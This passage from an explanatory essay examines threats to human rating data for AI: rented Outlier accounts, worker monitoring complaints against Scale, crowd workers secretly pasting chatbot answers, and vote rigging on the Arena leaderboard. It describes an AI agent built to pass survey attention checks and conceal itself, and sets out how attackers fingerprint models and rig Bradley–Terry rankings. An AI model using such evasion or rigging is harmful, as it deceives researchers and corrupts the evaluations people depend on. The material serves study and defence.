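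AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the work. Outlier didn't answer directly. It said that every contributor must pass identity verification before getting any work, that it also monitors behavior on the site for signs of fraud, and that it promptly investigates suspicious accounts and deactivates them where necessary. An American student who worked for Outlier in Germany told the reporters that the company had begun banning far more people.

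The investigation relies on a few conversations with sellers, so it is no basis for estimating what share of Outlier's ratings come from borrowed accounts. It does show that an identity check at sign-up is weak evidence of who is doing the work a month later.

### One check, thousands of ratings

When a shop requires a purchase for each review, a cheat has to pay for every false one. In the earlier example of a $25 product on Amazon, each refunded review cost the seller at least $19.37. With an identity check, a cheat pays once per account, so the cost per rating depends on how long the account lasts.

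Suppose a working account costs $100. Rehan had asked for roughly that much before his last demand, though his was not a real price.

| Ratings before the platform blocks the account | Cost of the account per rating | Cost of a refunded review on Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $20.00 | $19.37 |
| 100 | $1.00 | $19.37 |
| 1,000 | $0.10 | $19.37 |
| 5,000 | $0.02 | $19.37 |

To deter cheats as well as the purchase requirement does, the platform would have to block the account after about five ratings. It could instead make accounts harder to get, but an account that lasts 1,000 ratings would have to cost more than $19,000.

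The comparison is a little unfair to identity checks, because one AI rating matters much less than one review. A cheat who wanted to change 1% of the choices in a set of 500,000 comparisons would need to control 5,000 of them. But a cost per account is a bad deterrent to someone who needs that many ratings, because each account can supply many of them. Five accounts that each lasted for 1,000 ratings would cost $500, while 5,000 refunded purchases would cost nearly $97,000.

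Outlier also pays for the ratings. At $35 an hour, someone who pays $100 for an account earns it back in about three hours and makes a profit after that. Most people who borrow accounts probably want only the wages and don't care which reply wins. But someone who wanted one model to win could use the same accounts and would be paid for it.

Repeating the face check should make selling accounts much less attractive. The buyer can't pass the next check without the original owner, who has already been paid and has little reason to help. Repeated checks do less to deter renting, because an owner who keeps half the wages has a good reason to complete the check whenever Persona asks. If the owner charges $5 per check and the account produces 500 ratings between checks, the checks add one cent to the cost of each rating.

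Withholding pay is probably a stronger deterrent. Suppose a platform pays a week in arrears and keeps the money if it finds that someone else did the work. Twenty hours at $35 is $700, so a ban would cost seven times as much as the account. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) summarises a notice in which Scale warns workers that its automated detection can lead to suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single screenshot. But a mistake would cost an honest worker the same $700, and a system that wrongly flagged 1% of 900,000 workers would flag 9,000 honest people.

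### Forty accounts that look like a consensus

A person who rates from several accounts can also make one opinion look like agreement between independent people. This makes a developer too confident about what raters prefer, even if the person didn't intend to cheat.

Suppose an operator runs m accounts that all compare the same two replies. Write σ² for the variance of one account's choice, and ρ for the correlation between the choices of any two of the operator's accounts. If the accounts were independent, the total of their choices would have a variance of mσ². The correlation adds ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of accounts, which makes the variance 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large. So if a developer collects n ratings from groups like this, they are worth only as much as

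n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ratings. Statisticians call this the effective sample size.

Suppose five operators run 40 accounts each. All 200 accounts compare two replies, and 120 of them, or 60%, choose reply A. The developer mistakenly thinks it has heard from 200 people.

| Correlation ρ | How often two accounts of one operator agree | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 200 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 41 |
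| 0.5 | 76% | 10 |
| 1 | 100% | 5 |

With 200 independent raters, the 95% confidence interval for A's share runs from about 53% to 67%, so the developer can be fairly sure that people prefer A. With an effective sample of 41, it runs from about 45% to 75%, and people might well prefer B. A correlation of only 0.1 between accounts run by the same operator is enough to widen the interval this much. At that correlation, two accounts of the same operator agree 57% of the time and two unrelated accounts 52% of the time, a difference too small to notice in a few answers.

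Opening more accounts adds little information. When ρ is 0.1, an operator's accounts never provide more information than ten independent raters, however many accounts the operator has.

The value of ρ in practice is unclear. It is 1 if one person gives the same answer on every account. But Mugo said he had a team, and if 40 people each read the replies and judged them independently, ρ would be near zero, even if one man controlled all their accounts. It would rise if he told them what to choose or if they copied each other.

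Developers may also buy only a few opinions on each pair of replies. If a specialist project has 200 accounts, 40 of them belonging to one operator, and three accounts chosen at random judge each pair, the operator's accounts will be the majority on about one pair in ten. If they give matching answers, the developer will see agreement and may well consider those labels its most reliable. In a pool of 900,000 accounts, two of the 40 would almost never judge the same pair, so the danger depends more on how many people qualify for a project than on the size of the platform.

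The formula corrects only for overconfidence. If an operator votes for B because they want it to win, A's share will be too low, and widening the confidence interval won't correct it.

AlgorithmWatch notes that family members may also take turns on one account, as they do elsewhere in online gig work. Suppose one sibling judges 90% of test questions correctly and the other 60%. If they share the tasks equally, the account's record will be about 75%, which is accurate for neither of them. If a developer then gives the account difficult work, the quality of the ratings will depend on which sibling does it.

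### Why workers borrow accounts

Outlier bases pay on the customary rate in the country where the worker signed up, so the same work earns much more on a German account than on an Indian one. "Sanjib", who answered Tudor's advertisement, offered access to an Indian account for $25, but few people want Indian accounts because the pay is so low. According to AFP, Antonio Casilli of the research group DiPLab found that most data labellers live in low-wage countries, while pay is normally much higher in America and Europe.

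At $35 an hour, a hidden worker who gets 40% earns $14, and the account's owner keeps $21 without doing any of the work. AlgorithmWatch compares this to colonialism because Europeans profit from their citizenship while people in poorer countries do the work. The hidden worker accepts the split because the alternative is worse. A Kenyan who had worked for Remotasks, for example, lost that job when the platform left Kenya, and may have no account of their own to go back to.

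Scale could remove much of the demand for borrowed accounts by paying the same rate everywhere. This would be expensive and would not help people in countries where the company offers no work, but it would address the reason people trade accounts, while new identity checks only make the trade harder.

A worker who hides their identity may still do careful work. Victor told the reporters that accounts get suspended for poor work, and that he kept his by submitting good work. He was advertising himself, but he does have an incentive to be careful, because losing the account would mean losing his income. Workers who use their real identities may also submit rubbish. Futurism describes internal documents, obtained by the magazine *Inc.*, about a Scale programme called "Bulba Experts" that trained Google's AI systems. The programme was supposed to employ experts in their fields, but between March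 2023 and April 2024 it received a flood of spam, including gibberish, false information and text written by GPT models. In many cases the people who sent it still got paid. Spam that reaches Scale doesn't necessarily reach Google, since a data company can filter the work before delivery. Knowing who sent the spam would have helped Scale keep those people out afterwards, but someone would still have had to recognise it as spam first.

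Outlier's incentives may encourage workers to rush and to share accounts. Thomas Le Bonniec, a sociologist who studied the platform for two years at DiPLab, said workers had told him of bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026). Someone working all 24 hours would have about seven minutes per task, and someone working sixteen hours would have less than five, so the target would be much easier for two people sharing an account.

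Whether a borrowed account harms the data depends on what the developer wanted from the rater. If the task is to check a proof or apply the developer's written instructions, a Kenyan mathematician using an Italian account can do it as well as an Italian one. The developer can test the work directly, for example with golden questions, and has little reason to care about the rater's nationality.

Account borrowing matters a great deal if the developer wanted the opinions of people in a particular country. Suppose 70% of Canadians prefer reply A, but only 40% of people in another country do. If people in that other country run 30 of 100 Canadian accounts, the developer will record 61% for A, even if every rater read both replies carefully and answered honestly.

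The same goes for credentials. If a doctor passes the checks and rents the account to someone with no medical training, the developer will give that person's judgement of a diagnosis more weight than it deserves. Account sharing can also prevent a customer from finding out who has seen its unreleased model or confidential documents, which it may have shown Outlier's workers on the understanding that it could. AlgorithmWatch asked whether account sharing could give malicious people access to sensitive material, one of the questions Outlier didn't answer directly.

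### The complaints about monitoring

A platform has to watch people work to find out who is at the keyboard between face checks. Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, reports that noyb filed five complaints against Scale on 27 October 2026 under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. Each was on behalf of an individual worker. Two went to the Austrian regulator and one each to the French, Italian and Dutch regulators. Scale has no main office in the EU, so no single regulator takes the lead, and the four could in principle reach different conclusions.

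The complaints concern tracking software, repeated biometric checks and unanswered requests for data. Four workers asked for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026, and noyb says none got an answer.

DiPLab, which helped with the complaints, also published a report on how AI-training platforms monitor their workers. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Reuters coverage, up to 19 trackers monitored people while they worked, and the software recorded keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab found that someone could turn the resulting file into a video replaying an entire work session.

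EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) describes some of the evidence. For the Dutch complaint, a recording of one worker's network traffic on 22 May 2026 showed connections to trackers associated with LinkedIn, Google, Fullstory and others. The French complaint alleges that Fullstory logged the worker's cursor and keyboard activity. Ghostery, which makes tracker-blocking software, provides some independent support. Its page *outlier.ai* lists Fullstory on 68% of the site's pages, Facebook on 62% and TikTok on 59%. These figures may include public pages that advertise the jobs, so the traffic recording is better evidence of what happens during work.

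Scale rejected the allegations on 28 October as "unfounded and inaccurate". It said it discloses its practices and workers consent to them. The company said it uses its tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect customers' confidential information and pay people accurately. It also said it doesn't sell workers' personal data or use it to train customers' models.

Some projects also require workers to switch on a separate screen-recording tool themselves. Popular AI describes the tool's notice, dated August 2026. The tool captures the screen about once a minute and can sometimes record video, which may include other browser tabs and personal messages. Scale deletes ordinary captures after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation, and may keep video for 90 days. The tool doesn't use the webcam or microphone, or log keystrokes. These limits apply only to this tool, so they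 don't disprove the allegation about Fullstory.

Workers had already complained in The Guardian's *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps* that a program called Hubstaff monitored them constantly and could take pictures of the websites they visited. A source at Scale told the newspaper that the company used Hubstaff to pay people accurately, not to "actively monitor" them.

Scale's statement about consent fits poorly with its own notice. For screen monitoring, the company relies on its "legitimate interests" rather than consent. Using legitimate interests as a legal ground requires weighing the company's needs against the worker's rights. Workers who refuse monitoring can still take unmonitored projects, but can't do paid work on monitored ones. Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, and it's hard to call a choice free when refusing means losing wages. Scale's 2025 privacy policy also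 gives legitimate interests as the ground for identity checks. The GDPR has a stricter requirement, usually explicit consent, for face measurements that identify a person, so whether the checks comply may depend largely on what Persona asks workers to agree to before the scan.

The advertising trackers look harder to justify than the identity checks. Because people trade accounts, Scale has reason to ask for a second selfie, and perhaps to look at how someone works. Sending data to TikTok or Facebook seems unlikely to help it catch a borrowed account. Lisa Steinfeld Leiser, a lawyer at noyb, asked, "Why should LinkedIn or Facebook know which tasks you're working on?" Scale's policy does disclose that it shares personal information with social networks and advertisers, but this is for marketing, and Scale could stop without weakening its fraud checks.

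No regulator had found wrongdoing by 3 November, when Popular AI reviewed the dispute, and noyb gave no date for a decision. If the regulators object to the repeated face scans, platforms will find it harder to check that the same person is still using an account in Europe, where owners can earn the most from renting out their accounts.

A complete recording of a session could show that somebody scrolled through both replies and spent four minutes on them, which is better evidence of attention than a passport check. But it tracks the screen and the mouse, so unless the software can recognise people by how they type, it won't show that the account's owner is in Madrid while the person doing the work is in Nairobi.

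Scale could limit the intrusion by keeping its strictest checks for projects where the rater's country or profession affects the answer, and by testing the work on other projects. A personhood credential, which would let people prove that they are real and hold only one account without saying who they are, might also replace some passport checks and face scans, but it wouldn't stop them from lending the account to someone else.

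## Survey panels and verified people who let a language model answer

A rater can pass every identity check, work from their own account, open both replies, and then ask ChatGPT which one is better. Most of the evidence on this comes from survey panels, which recruit people online for academic studies and for AI rating.

Two of the best-known platforms are Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and Prolific. MTurk's *Important updates on MTurk marketplace integrity, Worker identity and Requester tools*, a post from about the start of 2020, describes its checks at the time. American workers supplied official ID and completed a tax interview. A phone code helped limit each person to one account, and software analysed devices and network locations to check where people were. Prolific has advertised "100% human, ID-checked participants", according to *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online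 behavioural research*.

Researchers often add their own conditions. *PlaylistEval* (2026), a test of AI models that judge video, had MTurk workers choose between two answers. The workers needed at least 1,000 approved tasks, a 95% approval rate and Amazon's "Masters" qualification. One task in ten was an attention check with an obvious answer, and workers had to explain each choice in at least 20 words. A worker could use a language model for both the choice and the explanation.

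### Summaries written by ChatGPT

For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid MTurk workers $1 each in June 2023 to summarise a medical abstract in about 100 words. They chose a task that is tedious for people and easy for ChatGPT.

To estimate how many workers had used a language model, the researchers trained a classifier on older summaries written by people and new ones written by ChatGPT. It was right 99% of the time in tests, and 97% of the time on abstracts it hadn't seen. Of the 46 summaries that workers submitted, the classifier gave 21 (46%) a better than even chance of coming from a language model, and 15 (33%) a chance above 98%. Keystroke records showed that only five summaries contained no pasted text, and the classifier labelled all five as human. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval for the lower estimate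 is wide, from 20% to 45%.

The follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), found that about a third of 168 Prolific workers used a language model for the same task. The researchers then randomly assigned another 720 workers to nine versions of the task. An estimated 27.6% used a language model when there were no restrictions, compared with 15.9% when the instructions directly asked them not to and the abstract appeared as an image, which made it harder to copy. Asking people to use their own words had no clear effect.

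Workers' own reports of whether they had used a language model were unreliable. Of 31 people caught by the strongest evidence, such as pasted fragments of ChatGPT's web page, only 11 admitted using it. Quality checks wouldn't have helped either, since the summaries attributed to language models kept 40% of the abstracts' key terms, compared with 31% for the others.

### Westwood's AI respondent

These workers still opened the task and submitted the answer themselves. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that could complete a whole survey alone. It used OpenAI's o4-mini model and a prompt of about 500 words, and gave each simulated person a consistent background.

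Westwood gave the agent 20 standard attention checks 300 times each, and it made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. To avoid giving itself away, it also declined 97.7% of requests for things few people can do, such as quoting the American constitution exactly. Each response cost about five cents to generate, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*, while a person typically earns $1.50.

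In another experiment, the agent chose China 86.3% of the time when asked to name America's main military rival. After Westwood added one sentence telling it never to answer negatively about China, that fell to 11.7%. Someone with an interest in which AI model wins a comparison could presumably give a similar instruction.

The panels replied that passing a survey's checks is much easier than staying on a panel. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, point out that an agent would also need a credible account and a long history that didn't look suspicious next to other people's. They criticise Westwood for withholding the code, and for treating autonomous agents and people who get help from a chatbot as one problem. One author works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's study rejected their letter.

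Verasight, another panel company, accepts in *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025) that undetected agents could bias results but argues that solutions exist.

Prolific also funded a study of 13 survey providers, described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Prolific's detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 of the companies and about 16% of 400 responses from MTurk. In a trial, the detector had correctly sorted 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial stake and that outsiders couldn't test the detector. The objection is reasonable, but independent researchers have found worse results, which makes the 16% for MTurk, a Prolific competitor, harder to dismiss.

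### Measurements from 2026

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person. This showed which tests real people fail. They kept the five that flagged many agents but few people, then ran them on seven online platforms.

At least one of the five tests flagged 2.4% of the people tested in person, 6% of Prolific's participants (12 of 200) and 41% of those recruited through MTurk. Chance could easily explain the difference between Prolific's participants and the in-person group, but not the difference between MTurk's and the in-person group. MTurk has since announced that it would stop accepting new customers from the end of July 2026.

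An agent built with full knowledge of the tests escaped detection every time, but it took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Whether that cost deters people depends on the pay. At $35 an hour, the rate in the advertisement for an Outlier account, 22.5 minutes would earn about $13, which is more than the agent cost to run.

The tests check for agents, so they may miss a person who asks a chatbot for help and then clicks the answer. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) looked for that behaviour in a survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They recruited about 50 people each from Prolific and MTurk, and flagged those who repeatedly pasted in outside text or admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of the Prolific group and 84% of the MTurk group. Around 41% of the MTurk group also had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been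 working together.

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) provide the best measurement for Prolific in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They obtained the chat histories of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly and matched the chat times to 712,930 Prolific submissions. ChatGPT had supplied part of an answer in 1% of submissions, and they detected no increase over more than three years.

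| Study | What it counted | Prolific | MTurk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues, both 2023 papers | Summaries that a classifier attributed to a language model | About a third | 33–46% |
| Xu and Malkin | People who showed a suspicious pasting pattern or admitted using AI | 8% | 84% |
| Zhang and colleagues | People who failed at least one of five tests for AI agents | 6% | 41% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions in which ChatGPT supplied part of an answer | 1% | Not studied |

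About 68% of the Prolific participants in Sehgal and colleagues' study had used ChatGPT on a submission at least once, but most did so rarely. 21 people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, or about 217 each, while the others averaged fewer than seven. People are also far more tempted to use a language model for a summarising task than for an ordinary questionnaire.

The 1% could be too low, because three-quarters of these people also regularly used other chatbots, and the researchers didn't see those chats. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, since everyone in the study was a regular ChatGPT user.

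None of these studies measured preference ratings for AI training separately. The nearest evidence is that 53% of the assisted submissions involved a choice, rating or other fixed form of answer, and 55% involved something subjective, such as an attitude, preference or evaluation. People were more likely to use ChatGPT on longer and better-paid tasks. Comparing long AI replies often takes longer and pays better, so I expect a rate above 1% for that work, though probably far below MTurk's.

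Workers risked little pay by using AI, since researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 decided cases in which the instructions clearly prohibited AI.

### Exposure without attention

A rating platform's log of exposure is complete, but it shows only that the text reached a screen.

Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, observe that an AI agent can answer a survey about shampoo fluently although it has never used any. Copied answers are harder to detect when workers compare two chatbot replies, because a language model can process both in full and its verdict may well be sensible. Checks for ignorance or nonsense are unlikely to catch a worker who copies that verdict.

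Platforms can collect other evidence of attention. Most of the error rates below come from Xu and Malkin, who didn't know for certain which respondents had used AI. They compared each signal with their own list of suspects, so the rates are approximate.

| Evidence | What it proves | How well it works |
|---|---|---|
| Time on task | The page stayed open that long | Suspects took longer than others (a median of 607 seconds against 372), though this could be chance |
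| Scrolling | The text moved through the window | Xu and Malkin didn't test it |
| Switching tabs | The worker left the page | Frequent switching classified 80% of people correctly |
| Mouse clicks | Somebody or something clicked | Useless: suspects averaged 72 clicks and others 69 |
| Copying and pasting | Text left the page or entered it | About 31% of people did one or the other at least once, so a single event proves little |
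| Typing pattern | A person probably typed the text | In Zhang and colleagues' study, it flagged none of the 211 people tested in person and all the autonomous agents, except the one built to evade it |
| Written reason | Somebody or something produced a reason | Two human judges missed 11 suspects and suspected six other people |

The 80% accuracy for switching tabs is only slightly better than clearing everybody, which would have been right 77% of the time because only 46 of the 199 people were suspects.

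Time on task doesn't reliably show whether a worker was careful. A minimum time would catch someone who clicks at random after one second, but it can miss a worker who consults a chatbot, because copying the text and waiting for an answer also take time.

Typing is more informative, but choosing between A and B requires no typing. A worker can read a chatbot's verdict on another device and click once, and even a full session recording might show only a pause. The developer can ask for a written reason, which at least creates some typing to analyse. According to *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*, asking people to justify their answers was the best practice until language models learned to write plausible justifications. How a worker enters the reason may now be better evidence than its content.

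Blocking copy and paste seems to be a mistake. When Xu and Malkin tried it on MTurk, at least 27.5% of participants may still have used a language model, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Blocking also removes a way to identify people who paste. Asking participants not to use a language model may work better on a good panel, since the researchers found no such use among the 50 Prolific participants they asked.

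### Checking the answers instead

A developer could check people's choices, for example with golden questions, and ignore how they work. These questions catch guessing, but a worker who copies a good language model will pass.

Measuring agreement may not catch raters who copy their answers from a language model. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared labels for texts from published research. Language models agreed with human coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other, while crowd workers agreed with the coders less. A developer who dropped raters for low agreement could therefore remove honest workers and keep those who copied.

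In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose rewarding workers only for what they add to a language model's answers. Their method fixes a weakness in Dasgupta and Ghosh's score, which is workers' agreement on shared tasks minus their matches on unrelated ones. Workers can raise that score by copying the same language model.

The new method first gets a language model's answer to each task. It then compares raters' answers only across tasks where the model gave the same answer. Suppose the model chose reply A on a group of tasks. Two raters who copy it will choose A every time, so their answers match on 100% of shared tasks and 100% of unrelated ones, and they score zero.

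Now suppose two careful raters and the model each identify the better reply 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The raters still agree on 68% of shared tasks. Where the model chose A, each rater also chooses A 68% of the time, so their answers to unrelated tasks match 0.68² + 0.32², or about 56%, of the time. Their score is the difference, about 0.12. Honest raters now earn more than those who copy the model, and the scoring doesn't require anyone to know the right answers.

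The method works less well if workers use a different model from the developer's, or if the model gives different answers each time. In tests on two sets of subjective labels, people's answers were more strongly related to each other than language models' answers were, as long as the developer and the cheating workers used the same model. This supports using the method against workers who simply copy some of their answers. The researchers concede that cleverer mixtures of honest and copied answers might need extensive checking against known answers.

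An honest rater who happened to agree with the model every time would also score zero. The score is therefore a poor reason to ban one person, but a developer could use it to estimate how much human judgement a dataset contains.

### What the reward model learns

If workers copy a language model's choices, the reward model learns the language model's preferences from data labelled as human. Suppose 60% of people prefer a short reply to a long one, and the language model always picks the long one. If workers copy the language model for a fraction q of the ratings, the share favoring the short reply falls from 0.6 to 0.6(1 − q).

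| Share of ratings copied | Short reply's share | Score gap in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 0.41 |
| 1% | 59.4% | 0.38 |
| 10% | 54% | 0.16 |
| 30% | 42% | −0.32 |

The damage is slight at the 1% that Sehgal and colleagues found on Prolific. The preference disappears at about 17%, and above that the developer trains its model to give replies that most people like less. Collecting more ratings from the same workers wouldn't help.

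The table also assumes that copied ratings are spread evenly. But a few workers do most of the copying, so a small project that recruited several of them could have a much higher rate than the platform's average.

Copying also spoils the human data that developers use to check AI judges. Suppose an AI judge agrees with people's real choices 70% of the time. If 30% of the "human" choices are copies of that judge's verdicts, the measured agreement rises to 79%. The developer might then replace more of its human raters with the judge because of this inflated figure.

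Developers sometimes use AI labels on purpose. *Skywork-Reward-V2* names the language models that labelled part of its data and describes the instructions they received. With that information, a developer can compare the AI labels with human ones or give them less weight. A developer whose workers secretly use a chatbot can't do either, and still pays for human work.

Some evidence suggests that AI use changes people's recorded opinions, but it is not conclusive. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues asked participants how ethical it was to complete surveys with AI, and those who failed the tests for AI use gave much higher ratings. The researchers treat this as contamination, but someone who has just used AI to complete a survey may sincerely think it is fine. The participants Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI differed from the others on six of nine opinion questions, but careless clicking could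 explain that. Only 67% of the suspects passed a simple comprehension check, against 91% of the others, while every chatbot the researchers tried passed it. Many suspects had therefore probably answered the multiple-choice questions themselves without reading them.

### What the rating is for

Whether a chatbot's help spoils a rating depends on why the developer asked a person for it. Coyne calls the three possible purposes extension, evidence and authority, and argues that each requires a different way of choosing and checking raters.

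Under *extension*, raters apply the developer's own judgement. Coyne's example is whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, which the developer is entitled to decide. OpenAI took this approach for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences. It said it was aligning the model to its researchers' preferences, and it counted low agreement with the researchers against people who applied to be raters. The developer needs raters who can apply its standard well, and a chatbot's help does little harm if the labels are right. But if a chatbot can apply the standard, the developer could use one itself for less money.

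Under *evidence*, raters help the developer find out something it doesn't know. When the question is factual, such as whether a medication dose is correct, a certificate should cover the raters' qualifications and show that they did the work themselves. The raters also need to judge independently. If three doctors are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If all three submit the same chatbot's answer, and the chatbot is right 80% of the time, the majority is also right 80% of the time.

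The evidence can also concern what a community thinks, such as whether it finds a song lyric offensive. Coyne advises against judging the quality of these ratings by official answers or by agreement between raters, because disagreement may be what the developer needs to measure. The raters have to be representative of the community, or else unusually good at judging what it thinks. For a representative sample, the developer needs to verify details such as each rater's country and age, and check that nobody is counted twice. Even a well-argued answer from a chatbot would be useless, because the developer is asking what these people think.

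Under *authority*, raters help decide how a system should behave, for example whether it should take a position on a political controversy. Coyne compares them to a small legislature. Their decision counts because of who they are, so they must be a random or representative sample of the public, and the developer must agree to accept the result. Testing raters for expertise or removing those who disagree with the developer would defeat the purpose.

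A chatbot could predict a rater's opinion perfectly and still have no right to decide for them. A rater could still ask a chatbot to explain an unfamiliar term, just as a voter can read a newspaper before an election. But a log of the chatbot's use looks much the same whether the rater asked for an explanation or a verdict.

| Purpose | What to certify | How much a copied verdict matters |
|---|---|---|
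| Extension | Competence at applying the developer's standard | Little, if the label is correct |
| Evidence about facts | Expertise, continuity and independent judgement | A lot, because several raters may repeat one mistake |
| Evidence about a community's views | Relevant facts about identity, uniqueness, personal judgement and a representative group | It defeats the purpose |
| Authority | Uniqueness, continuity, personal judgement and a random or representative group | It defeats the purpose |

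Real projects often mix these purposes. Coyne notes that OpenAI instructed raters to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without specifying whose idea of harmless to use. One rater might apply company policy while another gave a personal opinion. Coyne recommends splitting such a task into separate questions, each with its own raters and checks. A developer could then require raters to prove they are doctors for questions about medication, while still letting other people answer questions about what is offensive.

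## Anonymous votes and proof of personhood at Arena

A developer can give each question to the right kind of rater only if it knows something about its raters. The operators of Arena, the public ranking site, know very little about its voters because anyone can open the page and start voting. The site began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later operated as LMArena.

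Arena shows a visitor two replies from unnamed models and calls the comparison a battle. The visitor votes for one reply or declares a tie, and Arena then draws a new pair of models, even if the visitor stays in the same chat. The site ranks the models by Bradley–Terry scores fitted to the votes. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires a model to have at least 1,000 votes to join the public ranking.

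Arena scales its scores so that a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. On that scale, a model 20 points ahead of another should win about 53% of their battles, so models several places apart can be almost equally good.

By June 2026, visitors had submitted more than 10 million comparisons, and Arena's evaluation sales were running at $100 million a year, The Next Web reported. That was more than three times the December rate, although the chief executive acknowledged that revenue depends on how much customers use the service. SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026) reported that the company's value had tripled in the seven months to January. In October, investors valued it at $3.1 billion, according to the financial site HedgeCo's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

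Model developers have much the same motive to cheat as Amazon's sellers. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) write in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that a high rank brings "substantial promotional benefits". Cheating on Arena is also cheaper in one respect, because voting is free, while a seller pays for a product and a commission to get a false review with a badge.

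### Why Arena hides the names

Unlike shoppers, who have to know which product they are reviewing, Arena's voters must not know which models they are comparing. Arena discards votes when a reply reveals a model's name.

Hiding the models' names protects against voters with a stake in the result, which a purchase record can't do. If a developer pays 1,000 people to favour its model but they can't recognise it, they don't know which reply to vote for, so their votes add noise without giving the model an advantage. Hiding the names also protects the ranking from the bias of honest voters who like one company.

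The developer would also have trouble checking that it got the votes it paid for, a problem that discourages vote-buying in elections with secret ballots. Sellers in the Facebook groups refunded a buyer once the five-star review was public, but Arena doesn't display votes under voters' names, so the developer would have to trust its recruits or ask them for screenshots.

The drawback of this protection is that voters can judge only the two replies. They can't consider what a model costs or how a company treats its users' data, whereas a shopper can complain that a kettle was overpriced.

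### Recognising a model from its answers

Blinding fails if voters can work out which model wrote a reply. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, a paper by researchers at Google and four universities, tested this on 22 models from Arena's list. The researchers collected many replies from each model to the same prompts and trained a simple classifier on the words in them. With well-chosen prompts, it could tell a target model's replies from other models' more than 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used only reply length was right about 70% of the time.

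A classifier with 95% accuracy would be wrong about most of the replies it attributed to the target model, because any one model rarely appears. The simulated ranking had about 129 models, so a given model would take part in about one battle in 65. In 1,000 battles, the classifier would see about 15 replies from the target and recognise nearly all of them, but it would also wrongly flag about 100 of the other 1,985 or so replies. The votes cast because of those errors would be spread over more than a hundred models, so they wouldn't help any one of them much.

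The researchers added simulated false votes to Arena's historical records to find out how many it would take to change the ranking. They assumed the attacker recognises models with 95% accuracy.

| Change in the model's rank | Votes for or against it | Prompts the attacker has to submit |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 3rd to 4th | 3,125 | 196,000 |
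| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The paper's headline figure is about a thousand votes, but moving one of the top five models by one place took between 163 and 3,125 votes. The third-placed model was hard to move because it already had 77,509 votes, compared with 14,514 for the leader. Models near the bottom had fewer votes and were easier to move.

New models are probably the most vulnerable to rigged votes. They have few votes, and Arena shows them more often to collect votes quickly, so an attacker would need fewer prompts to find one. Journalists and customers also pay most attention to a model's rank when it is new. A developer promoting its own model has a further advantage because it knows far more than an outsider about how that model writes.

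The research involved no false votes on the real site. Arena told the researchers that it wasn't aware of any attempt to manipulate the ranking, but this is only weak reassurance, because Arena wouldn't have noticed a successful attempt.

### How a vote between two models can move a third

An attacker who votes only when the target model appears wastes almost every prompt. Min and colleagues showed that votes in the other battles can also help the attacker, because the Bradley–Terry model links all the scores.

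Suppose there are only three models, A, B and C. A has won 60 of its 100 battles against B, and C has won 55 of its 100 against B. A and C have never battled each other. The gap between two models' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that one beats the other, so A is ln(60/40), or 0.41, ahead of B. C is ln(55/45), or 0.20, ahead of B, so the ranking is A, C, B.

Somebody who wants C to win now casts ten votes for B against A.

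| | A's lead over B | C's lead over B | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.41 | 0.20 | A |
| After ten votes for B against A | 0.18 | 0.20 | C |

C is now first, although nobody has cast a new vote on any of its replies. The ranking compares A and C through their records against B, so making B look stronger against A also makes C look stronger than A. With more than a hundred models and millions of votes, each vote has a tiny effect, but the attacker can use every battle instead of about one in a hundred.

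The researchers tested this on about 1.7 million historical votes covering 129 models. When they rigged 20,000 new votes, the target models rose by about ten places on average, compared with about four when they rigged only the battles that included the target. In another test, the target rose five or six places without appearing in any of the new battles. Adding 100,000 votes from ordinary users at the same time made little difference.

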